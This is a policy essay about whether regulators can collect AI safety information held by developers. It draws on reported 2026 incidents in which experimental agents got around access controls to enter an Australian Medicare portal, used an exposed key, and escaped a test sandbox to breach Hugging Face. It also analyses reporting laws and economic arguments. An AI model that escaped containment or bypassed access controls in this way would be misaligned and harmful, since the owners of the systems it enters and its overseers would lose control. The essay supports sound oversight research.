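# Whether a central regulator can gather safety information dispersed across AI developers

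## What a regulator would need to know, and who holds it

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call them frontier developers and define them by the computing power they use in training, and often by revenue as well. These companies hold most of what is known about the dangers of the models, and each knows mostly about its own. People disagree about whether a central regulator, meaning a public authority that receives safety information from many developers and may act on it, can gather and use this information. An incident in Australia in 2026 helps illustrate the question, because there is now a public, almost hour-by-hour account of how one piece of information travelled from OpenAI's records to the Prime Minister's office.

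### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model worked as an agent that could browse websites and run commands without a person approving each step. One of its tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement. After repeated blocks, the agent found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, run by Services Australia, with aggregate figures on the national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical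 records.

The news then travelled as follows.

- 18 June: the agent gains access to the portal.
- 12 August at the latest: OpenAI's security team records the intrusion internally.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's cybersecurity staff find the email.
- 15 September: they confirm the flaw and inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that runs the Australian Cyber Security Centre.
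- 17 and 18 September: the agency briefs the advisers of Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, and then Gallagher herself.
- 19 September: her team tells the Prime Minister's office, and Australia's AI Safety Institute hears of the incident.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a government transcript, gives the dates 18 June, 10 September and 15 September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, also gives 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) confirms the discovery in August and the email of 10 September. The more detailed steps come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages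 that Gallagher tabled in parliament. Its timeline puts the access between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in California.

### Four problems

For 55 days, from 18 June to 12 August, nobody knew what the agent had done. OpenAI had a record of it, but no one had read it, as it was one run among what the company later described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI began searching only after other agents of its own attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. The search is still under way. It reaches back to November 2025, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing, and the company expects it to take months, according to Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*. The Australian side noticed nothing either,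 and the government's inquiry will examine why, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. This is the problem of producing information, and a duty to report does little to solve it because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

This delay may also have been the most harmful. Agents attacked Hugging Face less than four weeks after the break-in at the Medicare portal. If someone at OpenAI had read the June record in June, the company would have known that one of its own agents would get around access controls to finish a task. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have changed its July tests as a result.

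For the next 29 days, OpenAI did not tell Australia what it knew. Economists call this an information asymmetry, where one party knows relevant facts that the other does not. The problem here is disclosure, since the holder of information may stay silent for good reasons or bad. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". That is plausible for an intrusion that staff had to reconstruct from old records. It is less convincing given that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in person on 1 September and the subject did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia. Kwon later conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI eventually disclosed the intrusion, but when a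 developer never does, the result is under-reporting, the share of reportable events that never reaches the authority. Nobody outside can easily measure that share.

Government agencies, like companies, sometimes want to control who receives information. On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia wrote to the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

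The nine days after the email involved a different problem, conveying information. The information had left the company but went to the wrong people, and part of its meaning was lost on the way. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw it. OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability", so Services Australia treated it as one. Its staff confirmed the flaw, took the portal offline, began repairs and rated the impact as low. The written note for the minister recorded no regulatory implications. All of this was sensible if the problem was a hole in an old website. Someone concerned with AI safety would have asked what kind of model had done this, why it had carried on after being blocked, and where else it was running. The AI Safety Institute could have asked, but nobody had told it. A ministerial staffer raised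 the point by text message on 19 September, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

Gallagher said that officials had no clear understanding of the agent's actions until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. At the first announcement, Marles described the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which, as reproduced by IT-Online, described contacts that seem less normal. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model had received configuration data and operational logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried to bypass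 access controls and failed. In its email of 10 September about the Medicare break-in, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among the things it retrieved. The two texts may use the word differently, but an official who had only the email would still have thought the break-in less serious than the later statement indicated.

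The last of the four problems is aggregation, which means combining reports from several firms to show something no single report shows. The Medicare incident is a small example on the receiving side. Each of the four Australian bodies could see at most its own server, and only OpenAI could tell that the visits came from the same exercise. The problem is larger between companies. Lidovky.cz notes that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and competitors such as Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. One firm's records are not enough to determine whether an agent that breaks through access controls is a peculiarity of one experimental model or a product of training methods that several firms share. The answer, if there is one, is dispersed knowledge, meaning that many people or firms each hold part of it and nobody holds the whole.

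A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that Australia's government has since announced a new regulator and a duty of rapid notification. That duty concerns disclosure, and it would not have made OpenAI read its records sooner.

### What there is to know

Test results are the easiest kind of information to pass on. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for unintended behaviour. Their evaluation teams hold the results, nearly all of them in writing, and publish a selection in a system card, a document issued with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside testers, including government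 institutes, hold their own results. A score can omit information that matters more than the score itself. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine how agents complete their tasks as well as whether they do. For the question about skin medicines, a grader who looked only at the final figure could have marked the agent's answer right or wrong without learning that the agent had broken into a government server to look for it.

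Two parties usually hold information about an incident. The developer has a record of what its model did and what task it was working on, and the affected organisation has its own server logs. Services Australia, for example, went through its logs to check that OpenAI's notice was complete. The information is therefore mostly written down, but someone still has to pick out the relevant lines and identify them as an incident. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are harder to find out about because there is no injured party to ask questions. The failed attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare are arguably an example, and the public learned of them because the same search had found something worse.

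Outside investigators may see only the part of an incident that the developer lets them examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis, which ran to 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period did not include the break-in at the Medicare portal on 18 June.

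Outsiders know least about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. A released model has users who notice odd behaviour and researchers who probe it. The model that entered the Medicare portal had neither, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A developer will have plenty of written information about such a model in training configurations, access records and internal messages, but it writes these for its own engineers. It may never compile them into a document that an outsider could follow, especially if it does not plan to sell the model.

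A developer's security staff hold the information about its safeguards and security. They keep much of it in writing and much of it secret, with some justification, since a detailed description of a company's defences would also help attackers. Outsiders receive summaries. OpenAI, for example, has listed additional network restrictions, expanded monitoring and a block on live internet access in the research environments concerned, where agents now get web pages from stored copies. It adds that its present monitoring would have detected the June activity and paged a team for urgent review. That may well be true, but a regulator could not verify it without an audit, in which an outside party checks a developer's safety claims and practices using non-public information.

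A regulator would also need the judgement of staff, not all of which is written down and some of which could not be. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists decisions that employees made around the July incident: which tests to run on a model whose abilities nobody yet knew, how closely to watch it, how to react once it emerged that models were working together to break out, and how soon to restart work with the same models after a partial fix. The group is a critic and wants the company to answer for these choices, but its list fairly describes the work. Some of the reasoning will survive in messages and minutes. The rest is tacit knowledge, which its holder uses but cannot fully put into words or data, such as an experienced tester's sense that a result looks wrong.

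Staff could in principle give a regulator some of this information themselves, but confidentiality rules limit how freely they can do so. Riley (2026) reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material. Whether or not the accusation is justified, the dismissals give their colleagues a reason to be careful about what they say outside the company.

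### Who receives it, and what people disagree about

Several public bodies already collect parts of this information.

- United States: California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, the term in several state laws for events that a frontier developer must report, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers.
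- European Union: the AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents and safety documentation from the providers of the most capable models.
- United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share and has no legal power to demand them.
- Australia: the AI Safety Institute monitors, tests and analyses new models, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre takes reports of cyber incidents.

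Whether bodies like these can ever learn enough is where opinion splits, roughly into four positions.

1. Safety knowledge cannot be centralised, because too much of it is local, short-lived and tacit, an objection that the economist Friedrich Hayek raised against central economic planning.
2. Governments can compel reporting, and with clear duties, deadlines and penalties developers will hand over enough for a regulator to act on.
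3. Examiners must go inside the companies, since a written report can contain only what the developer has noticed and chosen to write down.
4. Voluntary disclosure and exchange among firms work better than compulsion, because people talk more openly about failures when they do not expect punishment.

The Medicare incident doesn't clearly favor any of these approaches. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have removed most of the 29 days of silence, but none of the 55 days before them. Resident examiners might have caught the break-in in June, but only if they had happened to read the right run out of billions. OpenAI came forward before any Australian agency had noticed the incident, which supports voluntary disclosure, but it did so late and while already under scrutiny over Hugging Face. A reporting duty on companies would have shortened the nine days inside the Australian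 government only if it had also named a recipient who knew what to ask.

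## The case that safety knowledge cannot be centralised

The oldest objection to a central regulator comes from a debate about socialism. Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without real markets for machines and materials would have no prices to calculate with. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) raised a different problem, which is that whoever makes the plans needs knowledge that other people hold. He asked whether it is easier to bring all of that knowledge to one authority or to give individuals the little extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together.

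### Hayek's argument

Hayek concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules, although someone still has to choose the experts. But people also use knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is standing idle. Society benefits from such knowledge only if the people who have it make the decisions that depend on it, or actively cooperate with whoever does.

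This knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so a planner has little time to collect it before the plan has to change. Managers adjust every day to things they did not know the day before, and one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver. Hayek thought economists tend to forget these adjustments partly because they look at statistical totals, which are much steadier than the underlying detail.

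Statistical totals also omit details that may decide a particular case, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location, quality and other respects. Hayek concluded that knowledge of time and place cannot reach a central authority in statistical form, so the authority has to leave decisions that depend on such knowledge to the "man on the spot".

A person with local knowledge still knows too little about the rest of the economy to decide well alone, and prices provide the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

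Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, explained why some knowledge is never written down: "We can know more than we can tell." Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes this line and gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences these as one impression and could not list them.

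Local knowledge and tacit knowledge are different, though people who apply these ideas to regulation often treat them as the same. Hayek's shipper could easily tell a planner about the half-empty steamer, but it might sail before the planner replied. Faster reporting would help the shipper but not the bank manager, whose knowledge is tacit.

### Two readings

Economists disagree about exactly why a central planner would fail. One explanation is computational. The relevant facts exist, but they are too many and too scattered for a central authority to collect and process in time. Lange understood the objection to planning this way. He later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and expected an electronic computer to solve the planner's equations in less than half a second.

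On an epistemic reading, some facts come into existence only when people act. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. There was little demand to measure until people could buy one, so a faster computer would only have produced the same survey results sooner.

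Most examples in Hayek's essay fit the computational reading because they involve facts that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, such as the half-empty steamer. But Hayek also wrote that the data are never "given" to a single mind, and the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads the essay as being as much about creating information as using it.

The economist L. Lynne Kiesling and the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee write in Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* that regulators face two difficulties: some facts are scattered, and others do not exist yet. American agencies deal with scattered facts partly by publishing draft rules and inviting comments from those affected. But commenters cannot tell an agency how firms will respond to a rule that does not yet exist, or which technologies will appear after it.

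### The argument applied to AI

Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the American advocacy group Committee for Justice, argues that no government can regulate AI effectively. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, he says regulators do not know what AI should become, and that even if they did, politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control. Washington is arguing over whether Congress, federal agencies or the states should regulate AI, and Depp thinks people should first ask whether any of them can. He does not expect better data to help, because he regards uncertainty as a permanent part of innovation. Few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet or smartphones.

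A companion essay by Depp, *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, extends the point to safety. Depp argues that the dangers of AI, like its uses, often become known only through use, so fixed rules could lock in errors and prevent the experiments that would reveal them. He would rely on users, business customers, reputation and competition, which he expects to punish unreliable firms faster than any agency could write a rule. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* likewise cites Hayek for the view that no federal agency could match the distributed intelligence of a free society. AEI's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch* raises the more practical difficulty that officials would need to understand particular firms and industries as well as AI, and developers are competing for the few people who do.

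Some of these arguments address more than safety reporting. An authority can ask what a model did last June without knowing what AI should become, and a regulator may well need less knowledge than a planner. Not everyone who accepts Hayek's premises reaches Depp's conclusion. Kiesling and Lee accept that regulators will always be partly ignorant, but recommend regulating anyway, through pilot programmes and rules that expire unless renewed. Depp himself does not want a regulatory vacuum, according to his organisation's summary.

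His claim that dangers emerge through use is harder to dismiss. Nobody seems to have predicted that an agent with a question about skin medicines would break into an Australian government server, and OpenAI could learn that only by running the agent. But OpenAI was running an internal exercise with a model it did not plan to sell, so competition for customers contributed little to the discovery. The epistemic reading shows that somebody has to experiment, but not that only markets can do so. A government institute that tests models produces new knowledge in much the same way.

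Learning through use can also harm other people. In defending markets, Cosmos Institute notes that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, but the server in the Medicare incident belonged to someone else.

### A test result on a form

An invented example shows what a report to a regulator might leave out. A developer tests whether a new model can break into computer systems. The previous model solved 20 tasks out of 100 and the new one solves 12, although it is better at almost everything else. A tester suspects the score is wrong. She reads a few dozen transcripts and notices that the model tends to give up just after using one of its tools. She saw something similar in the spring, when a software update cut off the tool's replies. She tells her colleagues that the test setup produced the score of 12, which is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do. They repair the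 tool and repeat the test, and the model solves 34 tasks.

The developer then fills in a form, entering 34 out of 100 under "score" and "tool fault, corrected" under "known problems". Both entries are true, but they leave out much of what the developer knows.

- The circumstances: the tester knew about this tool and the spring update. By the time an official reads the form, engineers may have changed the tool again.
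- The differences: an official who counts tool faults across companies will put this one in the same category as a crashed server that affected no score.
- The suspicion: the tester may be unable to explain why she opened the transcripts at all, beyond saying that the result looked off.
- The remaining doubt: she may think that 34 is still too low because a few of the new runs also ended strangely. She has not worked out why, so she has nothing definite to enter.

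The loss could matter most at another company. If its testers use the same tool and nobody there becomes suspicious, the company will report its own 12 in good faith. An official with both forms would conclude that one model is much less dangerous than the other.

Some of this loss is avoidable. The developer could name the tool, describe the update and attach the transcripts, and a competent engineer at the regulator could then warn the other company. Her suspicion was tacit, but the fault it led her to can be described, and other people need to know about the fault. Tacit knowledge becomes a more serious obstacle when the regulator wants to check her judgement. If the first score had been an alarming 60 and the team had dismissed it as an artefact, the regulator would need somebody with similar experience to judge whether the dismissal was sound or just convenient. Hayek's argument leaves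 aside whether people have reasons to report truthfully, a problem that the economist Leonid Hurwicz later made central.

### How far AI developers resemble Hayek's traders

Hayek was writing about economies with millions of participants, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could easily contact them all. A Hayekian can reply that knowledge is also dispersed inside companies. OpenAI had evidence of the Medicare intrusion for 55 days before its security team recorded it, and during that time its management knew no more about the intrusion than the Australian government did.

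Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, makes this reply using the example of General Motors. The carmaker's head office had built elaborate controls to gather local information, yet a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable figures on sales of its own cars. Davidson takes this as evidence that planning fails when firms centralise it. But the company's response seems to point the other way. Its president, Alfred Sloan, dealt with the problem by requiring reports from dealers and hiring an outside firm to supply data on new car registrations, which gave him an independent figure to compare with the reports.

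Hayek conceded that scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, may be best left to a group of experts. More of AI safety depends on this kind of knowledge than the tin trade did. One example is whether shared training methods produce agents that break through access controls. By Hayek's account, experts with every firm's records may be best placed to answer that question.

Another difference is that the shipper kept what he knew in his head, whereas developers already have much of their evidence in logs. Davidson, following the economist Peter Boettke, would answer that logs contain information, which is what people already know, while knowledge is new and arises from the situation in which someone acts. Kiesling's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* also warns against equating the two. Cosmos Institute adds that any data set reflects somebody's earlier choice of what to record.

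OpenAI's unread record partly supports this answer. A log among billions of others is of little use until someone knows roughly what to look for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff did, and they searched the old records and found the June run. Nobody could have searched a shipper's memory like that. Logs preserve knowledge that would otherwise disappear, and people may find it too late to stop an incident but early enough to change the next test or rule.

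The biggest problem for the Hayekian case is the absence of a price. Services Australia was not buying anything from OpenAI, and the break-in did not change any price that either of them paid. In defence of markets, Depp points to customers and reputation, and Kiesling argues that prices communicate some private and tacit knowledge through what people do. For instance, a hospital that refuses to buy a model gives its developer some information even if it doesn't explain why.

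Mathematical results also support markets, and Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) cites them against Acemoglu. Mount and Reiter showed in 1974 that no arrangement can reach efficient outcomes with less information than competitive markets use, and Jordan showed in 1982 that no other arrangement can do so with as little. An arrangement without trade would need no information, but it would not be efficient.

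These theorems strengthen Hayek's argument about tin. They support it less for AI accidents, because competitive markets are efficient only if buyers and sellers bear the costs of what they do, and much of the harm from an AI accident may fall on outsiders. Reputation has limits too. Between 18 June and 24 September, customers could not have punished OpenAI for the Medicare break-in because the public did not know about it. The market discipline Depp wants depends on disclosure, so it cannot easily replace disclosure.

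Hayek's argument depends on prices. The man on the spot, he wrote, "cannot decide solely on the basis of his limited but intimate knowledge". Without prices to convey outside information, each developer's safety staff would learn from their own incidents and hear of other firms' incidents late or by accident. Hayek's reasoning still supports leaving many decisions with those staff, but it also supports giving them another source of information, such as a regulator or an exchange among the companies.

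### Whether AI makes centralisation possible

If the difficulty is partly computational, better computers should reduce it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI reduces it in two ways. AI can codify knowledge that used to be local, for example by learning an expert's rules of thumb from transcripts and eye-tracking data. It also lets a central office process more information, since models can now take in hundreds of pages or more at once and search much larger collections for relevant facts. *The Social Cost of Artificial Knowledge* similarly places AI between tacit and explicit knowledge.

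Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's work rests on the principle "co-locate knowledge and decision-making", as it is worded in slides on the website of the NBER, an American economic research organisation. Hayek wanted to do this by moving decisions to where the knowledge was, while they ask what happens when it becomes easy to move the knowledge instead.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager works with a physical asset, such as a café, and has local knowledge that the café needs to produce anything. All three parties choose how much effort to invest, and no contract can fix that effort in advance. They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds by joining, taken over every order in which the three could join. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if negotiations fail, which gives her more reason to invest.

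Two numbers determine the result. The first, λ, is at least 1 and measures how much more an investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the value of her investment a manager could realise without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive to invest is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them. Multiplying both by six gives the condition under which central ownership is certain to be better:

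λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has stronger incentives when it is the owner, so central ownership can win even if the condition fails.

All of this assumes that the knowledge can be transferred. If it cannot, a headquarters that owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager can do nothing with the other café. The advantage of directing the cafés together then no longer affects incentives, and total surplus is higher when the managers own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. Once AI makes local knowledge transferable, the condition above applies again.

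They treat processing capacity separately. With N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of them, and assuming that the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and an α of 0.5, λ has to exceed about 8.1 if headquarters can handle two of the managers, but only about 1.6 if it can handle all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is about businesses, but it applies roughly to regulation. The coordination gain λ would be the value of looking at several developers' incidents together, α would be how well each developer can manage its risks alone, and K would be the number of developers whose records the regulator's staff can read. Central reporting also requires fewer links. By the paper's count, six developers would need 30 links to inform one another directly and only six to inform a regulator.

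The model differs from AI regulation in some important ways. A headquarters owns the assets and profits from them, while a regulator owns nothing and mostly imposes limits. Nobody in the model hides or distorts knowledge that could be transferred. The model also assumes that managers cannot form coalitions with each other, which rules out companies exchanging safety information directly. We therefore cannot use it to judge whether a regulator would do better than such an exchange.

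The evidence from business is suggestive at most. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's head office took over similar decisions from its store managers. But shops produce sales data every day, while serious AI incidents are rare. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations, where safety-critical errors matter most, though they expect humans' advantage in these situations to shrink over time. They also accept that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, which fairly describes frontier AI in 2026.

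Other economists deny that AI solves the knowledge problem. Davidson argues that AI can collate information but lacks the contextual knowledge gained by acting in a particular situation, and that it is backward-looking because its training data come from the past. Parts of his case are now outdated. Writing in March 2024, he relied on a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data. An agent that finds its own way into a government server after repeated blocks seems able to do more than repeat what it has seen.

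Cosmos Institute has a better version of the reply, which is that someone has to decide what to record before an AI can learn from it, and that decision already involves much of the judgement the AI is supposed to replace. A system that reads safety evaluations for a regulator might spot the faulty tool in the example above, since the evidence is in the transcripts, but it would have more trouble with a danger nobody had thought to test for. Still, the essay concedes that AI can sometimes acquire tacit knowledge. Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves without anyone having put that skill into words.

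More AI also means more for a regulator to understand. A reply to Acemoglu from the University at Buffalo points out that a planning AI would have to model all the other AIs at work in the economy, including how they model one another. Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that a centralised intelligence would face the same challenge (relayed from the Wall Street Journal by the economics blogger DBx, 2026). A regulator may gain little from being able to read more records if developers' agents produce them just as fast.

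Acemoglu doubts that lack of knowledge is the only problem with centralisation. He writes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract grain during a famine that killed five million people. He is equally wary of centralisation by companies. Large AI developers gather information as their business, so he suggests reversing Hayek's argument and using regulation to keep information and power dispersed.

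That concern also applies to safety knowledge. A developer's management is closer to its testers than any public authority is. If AI becomes able to codify what an experienced tester notices, her employer will probably have the result first, and a regulator will see it only if the employer chooses or is required to share it.

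## The case for compelled reporting

Supporters of compulsory reporting would not leave that choice to the employer. They accept that safety knowledge is scattered, but most of it lies with a few companies that lawmakers can identify and courts can reach. A duty to report also demands much less than the planning that Hayek criticised, because developers still decide how to build and test their models while a regulator learns what went wrong.

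### The argument for a legal duty

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give the usual rationale for compelled reporting. Some industries can seriously harm people outside them, so governments and the public have an interest in hearing about dangerous events. AI developers know far more about their technology than governments do, and they may be reluctant to describe their own failures. Arnold and Llerena think a duty to report is especially useful while the technology is changing quickly and good practice is unsettled, because accounts of real incidents can resolve both factual and political disagreements.

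Such a duty would also be fairly practical, because the few companies concerned already keep records. Anthropic says it found most of the incidents it disclosed in October 2026 by going back through transcripts of its tests, in an account quoted by PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Once a company has found an incident, writing a short report takes little work. Some of this information also stays useful longer than news of a half-empty steamer. If agents have broken out of one test environment, another developer can still use the warning a month later.

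Supporters also point to gaps in what companies disclose voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, finds that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A later incident supports this finding. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

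Reporting would also benefit people other than regulators. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects that a body of reports would give evaluators real behaviour to test for, help insurers see which controls reduce risk, and help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. He also argues that policymakers need a shared way of describing failures before they can decide what to do about them.

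The United States has already tried one form of compelled reporting. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports from AI developers. Companies that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect this information every quarter, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The order required reports before anything had gone wrong, whereas the incident-reporting duties that American states have since adopted apply only after an incident.

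### The present duties

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its incident rules became the model for New York and Illinois. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. It replaces the article that lawmakers had added in 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to report incidents, and they can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply.

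| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Beginning of 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
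| Trigger | A critical safety incident, in four categories | The same four categories | The same four categories | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
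| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency | The AI Office |
| Content | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether internal use was involved | The same four items | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures |

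The American laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. New York's deadline may also start running earlier. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement on the original signing, developers must report whenever they "reasonably believe" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not wait until it was certain. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the four items that a New York report must cover, which are the same as California's.

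Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no fine if they don't. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary of the amending bill by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In both states only the attorney general can bring a case, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that victims in New York cannot sue under the act. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine frontier developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a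 turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

Nobody outside the Californian government can yet tell how well SB 53's reporting duty, the oldest of the state duties, works. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

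### The Hugging Face breach as a legal test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents running on its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's products, and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

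Many people would expect a law on AI incidents to cover this. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time, but all three define a critical safety incident identically, so the same analysis will apply in New York and Illinois from January.

The first category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their modification or theft, but only if death or bodily injury results. The breach injured nobody, so it falls outside this category whether or not the agents accessed any weights. Even the theft of the most dangerous model's weights would not have to be reported under this category if nobody was hurt.

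The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The agents did far too little damage to meet that threshold, although their behaviour was of the kind the legislature had in mind, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

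The third category is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had arguably lost control of agents that were on the internet against its wishes, but again there was no injury.

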